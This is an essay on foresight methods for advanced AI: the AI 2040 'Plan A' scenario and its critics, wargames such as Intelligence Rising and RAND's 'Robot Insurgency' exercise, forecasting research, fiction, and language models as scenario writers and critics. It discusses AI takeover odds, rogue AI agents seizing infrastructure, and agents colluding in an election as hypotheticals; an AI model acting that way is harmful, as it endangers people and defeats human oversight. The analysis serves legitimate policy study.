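| Plan C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
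| Plan D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Recommending something so unlikely can still be reasonable. By Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance by about half a percentage point. But Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and they come from people who had spent a year on Plan A.

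### Written forward, then repaired

The team wrote Plan A mostly forward, although it aims at a goal as a backcast does. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which appeared while Plan A was still in progress, recommends writing a policy scenario by asking what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. Alexander describes a similar rule for Plan A, in which the team decided that America would make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that serves their interests.

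The team did work backwards at one important point. It wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. So it added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story. This is the same reasoning as in the regulator's table, and the AI Futures Project says it changed the team's real policy priorities.

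The year in the title has a weaker connection to the method. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after 2040 only for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. Plan A therefore does not start from 2040 as a fixed goal and work backward to what it would require. "Normative scenario" accurately describes Plan A, but "backcast" describes only part of it, because much of the story explores what would follow if the United States chose well.

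Writing forward is a good way to notice that a government would break a promise, but it produces only one route. A reader cannot tell from the story whether the data centres in Mongolia are essential or just one way to deter cheating. The story also puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but by August the team was suggesting that the reverse order might be better, a variant it had also discussed in a supplement. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China as well (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarising his 80,000 Hours podcast interview). A backcast is most useful for showing what to do first, and the team reconsidered that step within weeks.

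### Other futures people want

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification because neither trusts the other. But its agreement would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, and people would keep the safe AI they already use. Plan A describes its own version of such a halt, called Plan S, and says it might be the better option. It rejects Plan S because it predicts that the halt would collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done in the meantime.

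The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two futures with different aims. In Tool AI, people get many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI from narrow systems and choose not to build independent agents. The other, d/acc (decentralised, democratic, defensive and differential acceleration), relies on bottom-up coordination, infrastructure that protects privacy, and systems built to withstand attacks. Someone who wants the d/acc future would reject much of Plan A even if it worked, because Plan A puts nearly all powerful AI in data centres that governments monitor.

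### Whether anyone would sign

A path can be consistent and still be politically unachievable. *Scenario Scrutiny* treats a believable success story as a minimum standard for a policy and says that having one is not enough to make the policy good. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks a crucial part, because it has elaborate rules for destroying compute but none for settling disputes before that. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi Jinping bargain and yell at each other until Xi gives in. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

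One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the status quo, and that the team would welcome a better one. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree over whether AI had become dangerous. That is a serious problem for Plan A, because governments might destroy data centres over a misunderstanding, or refuse to do so when they should.

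The critic also questions China's motive for signing, since China may not think that an American lead of about eight months is fatal. The author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said it would give the United States more reason to. Tóth Csaba, commenting on the announcement, argued that if politicians came to believe in superintelligence, the American government would probably take over the AI companies, which never happens in the scenario.

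Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is about what happens if the deal is signed and then fails. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a renewed race would go much faster than the one the deal stopped. Kokotajlo gives this danger as the reason for making progress reversible by destroying new data centres if the deal breaks down. The destruction would have to be almost complete, because after ten-thousandfold growth, destroying 99% of the compute would still leave a hundred times as much as at the start.

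### Whose values, and whose hopes

Anyone who writes a scenario about a desired future has to decide whose interests count. In Plan A, every American adult receives a dividend that starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200, rising to $9,000. Plan A calls this "a concession to political reality" and doesn't claim that it is fair. But it also assumes a president wise enough to give up the race, so it is selective about which political limits it respects.

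Privacy involves a similar choice. According to the critique, the plan caps the compute for AI services that are guaranteed not to keep customers' data at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and allows a million times as much for services without that guarantee. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A would still work with far more private use. The author accepted that governments might start Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought the other plans had the same weakness. Another commenter argued that governments able to carry out Plan A would always have reason to prefer a version without its privacy protections.

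Wanting a future can also make it seem more likely. In *The Good News*, Twyman describes the dread he felt after reading AI 2027, then treats AI 2040 as a more hopeful revision of the same forecast, with the decisive moment thirteen years later. He notes that its good outcome depends on leaders choosing wisely, but never mentions that its authors think leaders probably won't. *Scenario Scrutiny* had warned that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead its authors to overestimate its likelihood. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures.

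The economic predictions are especially easy to confuse with hopes. Output grows by about 50% in 2032, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubted that any realistic scenario could include such a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the predictions too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. That is probably true of the inspections, but much slower growth would not support a dividend of $1 million a year.

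The critic has the same difficulty with the Consortium, which makes one wise decision after another. The team assumes good judgement only for the United States, so the other members' decisions ought to be predictions, but nothing in the plan's voting or bargaining rules makes wise decisions likely. The team could reduce this confusion by marking each major step as an American choice it recommends, a response it predicts, or an outcome it only hopes for, and by giving probabilities for the predicted responses.

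## Role-play games and fiction

AI 2040 scripts how China's leaders respond to an American offer. In a tabletop exercise, someone playing China's president makes that decision, with her own goals, a few minutes to think, and no knowledge of what the other players are planning. Opposing players look for moves that would wreck the plot, which an author who writes every part and knows everyone's secrets can easily miss.

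The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar case for games in 1961. He argued that no straightforward analysis will predict how such a conflict ends or map every route it could take, but that games do generate these complications (quoted in Green, 2002, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*).

A lone author can still work out some of the moves. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to demand safety rules. But his team hadn't thought of the AI-designed lie detector until a player proposed it.

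### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI game is Intelligence Rising. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe its early development in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. They tested it at more than 30 events over two years, with between 3 and 70 participants. At first, players chose their own roles and could try any action, and a facilitator decided what happened. In one such game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, a secret AGI of uncertain safety, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars.

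The designers then wrote firmer rules for eight players. Two lead the American government, two lead the Chinese government, and the other four are the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Each player gets one sheet about their organisation and another about their character. A chart shows which technologies a laboratory must develop before it can attempt the next ones.

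A turn begins with negotiation. Players then choose private actions, such as espionage or a secret research project, and public ones, such as a new law or product. Each organisation has a limited number of "talent" points, which stand for skilled researchers, and rolls one die for every point it puts into a project. The facilitator works out the results, tells each team what it is entitled to know, and describes the new state of the world at the start of the next turn.

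In a hypothetical game, a company rolls one die for each point it has, and its project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company with five points has a 60% chance of success (1 − (5/6)⁵), and a rival with three has a 42% chance. If the rival secretly hires away two of the leader's researchers, worth one point each, their chances swap. The leader sees only that its staff have left, and has to decide whether to complain to its government, retaliate, or offer the rival a joint project. The players supply the reasons for their choices under time pressure, whereas the writer of a scenario would have to invent them.

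In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and players judge how well they met their characters' goals. They also record any rulings they disagreed with, because the facilitator's view of how the world works determines much of the story, and players may know more than the facilitator about some subjects.

Avin and colleagues noticed that players in almost every game kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. They also found that cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to end well. Cooperation came more easily when players started early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe system close to completion, and a shared threat sometimes led players to forgive earlier sabotage. Many players struggled with the number of research options and picked one at random or settled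 for the first that seemed good enough.

Some of this comes from the rules, because giving players research points every turn and showing them a chart of technologies encourages them to pursue more advanced technologies. The designers also added a measure of "world chaos" that rises with the side effects of AI, which gives players a reason to cooperate. Avin and colleagues admit that the confusion over options is partly a product of the game, though they think real laboratories may face it too. They had played only a small number of games under the new rules, and they tell players in every debrief that the game assumes faster progress than many experts expect. All the roles are powerful, so nobody plays a nurse whose job changes or a country that buys its AI from abroad.

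Facilitators later looked back on 43 games over four years and described similar themes. Races destabilised the world, players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and poor cybersecurity could undo a lead. Their account covers far more games than the first report, but it comes from people who ran the games, and using the same rules can produce the same themes in each game.

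### Crises designed in advance

The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when China has already stolen a copy of the American superhuman coder. The team starts there because it considers this the last point where its scenario is close to a robust prediction. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

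Most of these games end with superintelligence, which may or may not follow human intentions. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. Because every game starts with the theft and the superhuman coder already in place, the results show how people behave if AI 2027 is right up to that April, not how likely these outcomes are in the real world. A game that ends much as AI 2027 does is therefore weak support for the scenario, but the variety of endings suggests that the scenario's later events depend heavily on who makes the decisions.

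RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and need no preparation. They simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. RAND now says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds.

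*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and the other players are department heads. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has taken over vehicles, drones and robots, disrupted water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to advise the president even though nobody knows who carried out the attack.

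The players found that their best options were mutually exclusive. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if an AI system was acting alone, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

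The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, and the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so the players have to guess their goals. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and a plan written before the crisis. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the attack.

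RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first doesn't change what happens in the second. Nobody plays China or the AI agents, so the exercise lacks the opposing players who make Intelligence Rising unpredictable. It is closer to a written scenario that a committee discusses. It does produce a list of things officials would want and don't have, but the list partly reflects the exercise's design, since players who aren't told who attacked them will naturally ask for better ways to find out.

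Four groups played Robot Insurgency, starting in spring 2025. RAND counted 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts. The report doesn't separate the officials' views from the analysts', so readers can't tell whether the people who would sit in a real crisis meeting saw the crisis differently.

RAND published results from another scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists capabilities that would improve American preparedness, including better biological surveillance and early warning, closer monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, and more counterintelligence. Early warning of outbreaks would be useful whether or not AI was involved, so that recommendation doesn't depend much on the scenario being realistic.

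### Whether games predict

None of these AI games can be checked against the crisis it describes. The best evidence on how well role-play predicts decisions comes from ordinary disputes. Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including disputes over nurses' pay, government financial support for artists, and the division of revenue between American football players and team owners. Some people read a description of the dispute and predicted the decision using their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, predicted the decision from the same description. Other participants acted out the dispute, and the decision they reached counted as the forecast.

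*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) repeated the comparison with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. The table gives the share of forecasts that matched the real decision. The middle column leaves out the one conflict in the first study in which the parties didn't interact.

| Method | Six conflicts, 2002 | Five of the six | Eight conflicts, 2004 |
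|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 27% | 32% |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement in the first study came almost entirely from the one conflict without interaction, where they must have been right about 80% of the time. On the other five conflicts, they did no better than people guessing. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who had run similar experiments before Green, wrote in Knowledge at Wharton that he had never seen another method produce such large improvements. Armstrong (2002) also argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the first study's design had favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger.

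Imagining the other side's position is a poor substitute for playing it. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Armstrong and Andreas Graefe in which both experts and novices forecast badly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. One reason may be that people interpret the same facts differently once they have a side. In an experiment that Green describes, two groups read the same briefing on a lawsuit, but their estimates of a fair settlement differed depending on which party they were told they would represent. The real parties have this bias too, so including it makes a role-play more realistic, although it would distort a neutral forecast.

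Most of the role-players were students, not the people who made the real decisions, but they still did about twice as well as the alternatives. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that expertise didn't appear to affect accuracy, although the experts he asked had expected it to. Collaboration made no apparent difference either, which is evidence against the idea that role-players did better only because several people had discussed the problem. These results may not apply to scenarios about advanced AI, because a student can draw on ordinary experience to play an angry nurse, but nobody has experience of being an AI system that wants to escape, and few people know how China's leaders reason in private.

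The outcomes were also already known when the researchers prepared the descriptions, and a writer who knows how a dispute ended may stress the facts that mattered. Green had neutral observers write most of the descriptions, and any remaining hints were also available to the game theorists and unaided forecasters. Those hints could have raised all the scores, but they don't easily explain the gap between them. A more serious limit is that the 158 role-play forecasts in the first study covered only six disputes, so they are much better evidence about those six than about conflicts in general. Green's thesis also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters think of similar past conflicts and predict from how those ended. These forecasts were right 45% of the time, well below role-play, but the method takes less organising.

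The conflicts were also short, each depending on one decision, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising may last eight turns. If each turn depended on a single decision, and players matched the real one 62% of the time independently, they would get all eight right only about 2% of the time (0.62⁸). An author relying on unaided judgement, at 32%, would do so about once in nine thousand attempts. The experiments also tested only what people decide. In an AI game, dice or a facilitator determine whether a new technology works, and Green's results are not evidence that those rulings are reliable.

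This favours using games for narrow questions, such as whether a government would accept inspectors on particular terms, and playing the same question with many groups. Someone also has to take unwelcome answers seriously. In the late 1990s, the New Zealand power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators before the wholesale market changed. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought competitors would or should behave that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future" and that the company suffered for ignoring it. This is one manager's recollection, but it shows why a debrief should cover the surprises that players are inclined to dismiss.

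### Stories and objects from the future

Role-play games are good at producing decisions but give little sense of what it is like to live with them. Fiction can follow one person through an ordinary day, and some participants wrote stories like this in the workshop where Kokotajlo began his first narrative. Two methods deliberately use fiction this way.

Brian David Johnson developed science fiction prototyping as a futurist at Intel. Chips take so long to design that the company had to imagine how people would use computers years ahead. His 2011 book on the method describes five steps. The writer chooses a technology and builds a world around it, introduces the point where the technology changes something, follows the effects on people, finds the moment when a character has to adapt or act, and asks what the story has taught.

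The imaginary AI regulator could try this with software agents that handle welfare claims. In its story, the claimant's agent and the government's agent begin settling appeals between themselves in seconds. A woman loses part of her income in a settlement she never saw. She can't find anyone to complain to, so she borrows money for a better agent. The regulator might learn from the story that claimants need a right to see what was agreed in their name. It would probably not have found this using its scenario grid of companies and capabilities.

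Design fiction uses objects instead of plots. Julian Bleecker, a designer and engineer, set out the idea in a 2009 essay. A designer picks a possible change, asks what everyday object would exist if it had happened, makes a convincing version, and watches how people respond. The regulator could print the letter that tells the woman her appeal is closed. Officials who had approved the policy in a memo might notice that the letter has no telephone number when they hold it. Bleecker's studio later made a mail-order catalogue of invented products.

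Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught design in London, use similar objects to start arguments about which futures people want. They begin with a "what if" question, design things that would belong in the resulting world, and exhibit them. For *United Micro Kingdoms* (2013), they imagined England divided into four regions with different politics and technologies, and designed vehicles for each. Visitors can tell which region they would rather live in even if they don't believe England will break up.

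The best-known official use of fiction is the French defence ministry's "Red Team". From 2019, the ministry's innovation agency had science fiction writers and illustrators work with scientists and military staff to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. The armed forces then considered how to respond to them. In one published story, people live inside personal bubbles of filtered information, and the army struggles to evacuate a city because the inhabitants no longer see the same danger. The lesson is that a rescue plan can fail even with enough vehicles if it assumes that everyone will believe the warning. The ministry kept part of the work secret, so outsiders can't tell whether that lesson changed any training or equipment.

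Evidence about the effects of AI fiction is also scarce. Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, presents two graphic novellas meant to help the public debate AI governance. *The Steward* is about a well-meaning AI that erodes freedom in a city it manages, and *Fork the Vote* compares an opaque central AI with a network of agents that begin to collude in an election. Each novella branches into two futures. Ackerman leaves testing whether readers learn anything from the novellas to later research.

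An agency could cheaply test whether stories help its planners by giving half of them a story and the other half a plain memo with the same facts, then asking both groups to list the problems they would prepare for. If people who hadn't seen either text judged the story group's list more useful, the story would have been worth paying for. The agency should also ask both groups how likely the events are, to check whether the story distorted its readers' estimates.

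## Language models as writers and critics of scenarios

A language model, software trained to continue text, can play every part in a tabletop exercise that would otherwise need a group of people. It can repeat the exercise as often as the organiser likes. It can also draft a scenario or look for faults in one. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a mid-2025 survey that included 167 foresight experts, in which 63% reported using AI to develop scenarios.

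### Simulated players and experts

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In teams, 214 national security experts played out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulated the same teams. The models made broadly similar choices but could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it first wrote out a discussion among the team, in which the simulated players hardly disagreed. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

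In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. No people played, so the games can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Companies have since released stronger models, which may play differently.

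Green's student role-players forecast well partly because having a side changed how they read the facts. A single model that writes every role doesn't take a side. It also has access to everyone's secrets, unless the organiser runs a separate copy for each role and gives it only that role's briefing. Green's old disputes would be a poor test of models because the outcomes may be in their training data. For now, a sensible use of models is to run a game a hundred times, looking for flawed rules and overlooked moves, before people play it.

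Models can also stand in for the experts who list driving forces. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five specialists on Germany's energy system. The specialists are instructed to argue and not to converge too quickly, but they must eventually agree on every item. They settled on 15 factors with three states each. A cross-impact matrix for these factors needs 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 scores, which would take a human panel more than 31 hours at one minute per score.

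The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reasons for a score. But the model also assigns a confidence level to each score, which determines how much the score varies when the researchers test their results. On a scale from −3 to +3, the standard deviation is 0.2 at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong score for an influence, the test will barely change that score. People can intervene at any of the four stages, but no stage compares the model's judgements with those of real experts.

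*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applies a similar idea to generative AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of the group's answers between rounds. Agreement among people who know different things is some evidence that they are right. Experts simulated by one model all draw on the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

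### Drafts that people check

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) tested scenarios written by an OpenAI model about the risks of AI agents at work. The researchers recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, and each rated ten scenarios about their own job. On a five-point scale, the workers' ratings averaged 3.70 for usefulness and 2.96 for originality. A Google model's ratings averaged 3.38 for usefulness but only 1.80 for originality, perhaps because its training text had described such risks many times. The workers rated only the model's scenarios, so the study does not show whether a colleague would have written better ones.

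*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) compares its developers' military model with human experts. The model's campaign plans averaged 8.42 for quality, and the experts' 47 plans averaged 7.89. The evidence is weak because the developers ran the test and 89 of the 127 cases were historical, so the model's training data may have included the outcomes. The rival models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which date from 2023.

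Organisations have also tried language models in real planning. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared a traditional workshop with an AI-assisted one among 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms, but measured the managers' perceptions of the process. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* reports that a pilot in an Australian state government showed potential for better scenario generation and more efficient data processing. QUT promises a 60% cut in costs in the headline of *Outsmarting uncertainty*, the university's summary of the same work.

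Reducing the cost of scenarios is of little use if managers learn less from them. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* argues that participants should help create scenarios if they are to form new mental models, which was Wack's aim at Shell. Cristofaro et al. (2026) cite research in which people who used generative AI were often less mentally engaged than people who used a search engine or studied the material directly. A manager who is given a finished scenario may learn less than one who spends a day helping to develop it.

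RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting is a well-documented case of a foresight text drafted mainly by models. Sarma and colleagues worked on it from October to December 2025. The lead researcher wrote outlines, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later joined by Claude Opus 4.5, turned them into drafts using what they had learned in training. The team marked problems and asked for revisions over dozens of rounds. The drafts cited papers that did not exist, attributed quotations to the wrong people, and overstated how confident their sources were. They also repeated points and changed terminology from one section to the next. In a final pass, each co-author checked every reference, with some help from models.

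The team believes that using models this way let a few people produce a more comprehensive and rigorous synthesis in less time. This is an impression, because the report describes the kinds of error without counting them, and no second team wrote the same report unaided. The researchers saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots that all the models might share. Checking references would not reveal those, because it catches false statements but not omissions. The report also surveys existing forecasts and does not develop a scenario of long stagnation in AI. It is good evidence that models can summarise published views under close supervision, but it offers little evidence about whether they can think of futures that nobody has published.

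### Whether the futures come out alike

Language models produce likely continuations of text, so they may describe the futures that people already write about most. Cristofaro et al. pass on a warning about "hallucinated foresight", plausible stories that come from biases in the training data rather than real signs of change.

Experiments on other kinds of writing support the worry. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Drawing on several models therefore adds less variety than drawing on several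 people might.

Better prompts can make a model's ideas more varied. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch (2024) found that GPT-4's ideas for new products were less varied than those of groups of people under most prompts. The gap almost closed when they told the model to list short ideas first, then go back and make them bolder and more different. Personas look less promising, since simulated players described as pacifists played much like those described as sociopaths. None of these experiments used scenarios, and a set of scenarios needs different causes and outcomes, which is more demanding than different wording.

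### How Polyscene finds different endings

Abdelwahed and colleagues built their program, Polyscene, around a strict definition of when two stories differ. The program contains no language model. An analyst writes down which events are possible, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants. She also chooses a few facts, called drivers, and two stories count as different only if their drivers end with different values. If a war breaks out and a cartel splits in both stories, it doesn't matter which happens first.

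Polyscene searches all sequences of events up to a set length and discards those that break its rules. Each step by an actor must serve that actor's aims, respond to something done to it, or prepare for a later step that does one of these. Chance events, such as accidents, must have consequences. The story as a whole must change something the organisation cares about and end differently from how the organisation expects. Polyscene then returns one story for each remaining ending.

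The team's simplified oil crisis has five possible events: a war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, the cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the American economy grows. There are 14 possible sequences of up to three events, counting the empty one. Ten fail because they include a war or a split that leads to nothing. Two more, the empty sequence and a war with resupply but no embargo, fail because they don't change America's ability to buy oil. The remaining two are an embargo during a war and growth after the cartel splits.

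Asking a language model for several stories offers no such guarantee. If a model would choose among four endings with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, ten separate requests would produce the rarest ending only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the planner wouldn't know it was missing. Polyscene does not rank endings by likelihood, so it would return all four and establish that its rules allow no others. But it can never use an event that the analyst left out, whereas a language model might suggest one.

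In the case studies, Polyscene's endings included all three wars that broke out among its six countries, but the stories leading to them can be strange. In one, Ukraine asks Iran for help against Russia before Russia attacks, although the program's starting data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine. For four shipping routes, the team counts eleven endings, of which three came true. At the Panama Canal, Polyscene had ships diverting round the Strait of Magellan after a blockage. In reality a drought caused the disruption, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. The analysts had not included rail, so a manufacturer following Polyscene's scenario would have booked the wrong transport even though the ending came true.

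Allowing seven events per story instead of five also gave the six countries three more possible endings. Only the longer stories could contain both the war in Ukraine and the one between Iran and the United States, which overlapped in June 2025. Because endings must defy expectations, the set never includes an uneventful future, which planners also need. The team did not compare Polyscene's scenarios with sets written by people or language models, so the argument that it does better than either still rests on its design.

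### What a critic model can check

Models that judge scenarios often agree with one another, but they may all be wrong, so their agreement gives a planner weaker evidence than an independent second opinion would. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026), five models from different companies gave almost identical ratings for the complexity of 44 scenarios. The researchers say this shows consistency but doesn't establish that the ratings were correct. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas and gave the same verdict 82% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other only 44% of the time.

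The order of presentation also affected the verdicts. When the researchers reversed it, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict on significance and clarity in only about three-quarters of comparisons. It therefore helps to ask twice, with the order swapped, when using a model to choose between two scenarios.

*PHMForge* (2026) compared ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is no longer a leading model, with those of human experts on 30 scenarios about industrial maintenance. Their agreement was 0.71 on whether the stated answers were correct and 0.55 on realism, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model systematically overrated realism. If that holds for stories about AI, a model will be better at detecting that a factory opens after its chips are in use than at judging whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

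Another problem is that models tend to be too agreeable as critics. For this reason, Ackerman gave some AI assistants openly adversarial roles while writing the two graphic novellas. This is one author's experience, with no comparison group. *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025) found that some people use ChatGPT in corporate foresight to expand on ideas they already hold, which an agreeable critic will not prevent.

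A planner can test a language model as a critic before relying on it. The imaginary regulator could plant ten contradictions in a finished scenario, such as a law that takes effect before parliament passes it. If the model finds eight of them and raises twenty false alarms, it has caught 80% of the planted errors, but only 8 of its 28 warnings are correct. That may be acceptable for a check that takes a minute. This test can't measure whether the model notices that a possible future is missing from the scenarios, because the planner would already have to know about that future to leave it out deliberately. Where the planner can state a rule exactly, a program like Polyscene can enforce it at every step, so the planner doesn't need a language model to check it.

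### Probability forecasts are a separate task

Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, separates prediction from foresight, much as planners separate forecasts from scenarios. Models have a clearer record at prediction because events eventually show whether each forecast was right. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the leading models of mid-2025 appeared to beat the human crowd on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus but did significantly worse than a group of experts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses a fully prospective tournament about business ventures, in which models forecast before the outcomes are known.

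A model that does well in a forecasting contest may still write poor scenarios. It scores well by putting most of the probability on likely outcomes, but a useful set of scenarios has to include some unlikely ones. A planner who also wants a probability should ask for it in a separate conversation, before showing the model the story, because vivid detail may sway models as it sways people.

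## Testing strategies against scenarios, and the evidence that it helps

A planner can compare strategies with a stress test, working out how each one would perform in each scenario. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare scenarios to wind tunnels for testing whether a strategy can withstand turbulence. The usual aim is to find a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably in very different futures even if it isn't the best strategy in any of them.

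Britain's pandemic preparations show why planning for one likely scenario isn't enough. Mengesha and colleagues recount that influenza topped the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

### Three policies in four scenarios

Suppose the imaginary AI regulator is choosing among three policies. Policy A spends almost all its money on helping firms adopt AI and relies on developers' voluntary promises. Policy B licenses the largest developers and keeps a small emergency team. Policy C pays for many inspectors and helps hospitals and banks withstand attacks. The regulator scores each policy in each of its four scenarios. Progress is slow in Utilities and Workshops and fast in Gatehouse and Flood. A few companies control the best systems in Utilities and Gatehouse, but not in Workshops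 or Flood. The scores are made up, and higher is better.

| Policy | Utilities | Workshops | Gatehouse | Flood | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 2 | −10 | −10 | 13 | 5.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 |

A regulator who wants the best worst case chooses C, which never scores below 2. Decision theorists call this rule maximin.

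A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any policy achieves there. Policy B's regrets are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so its largest is 3. Policy A's regret in Flood is 13, because C scores 3 there and A scores −10. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore selects B, although B is not the best policy in any scenario.

Expected value requires probabilities. An official who expects slow progress might give Utilities and Workshops 40% each, Gatehouse 15% and Flood 5%. Policy A then has the highest expected value:

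0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 5.4.

So the regulator can justify any of the three policies with the same twelve scores, depending on the decision rule, and should check the assumptions behind each rule. Maximin needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set. If the writers had left out Flood, which has no counterpart in the British set of 2026, B would have had the best worst case. Maximin also ignores the six points that the more cautious Policy C gives up in Utilities compared with A, however likely Utilities is. Sarma and colleagues warn that losses from caution are easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that a regulation prevented.

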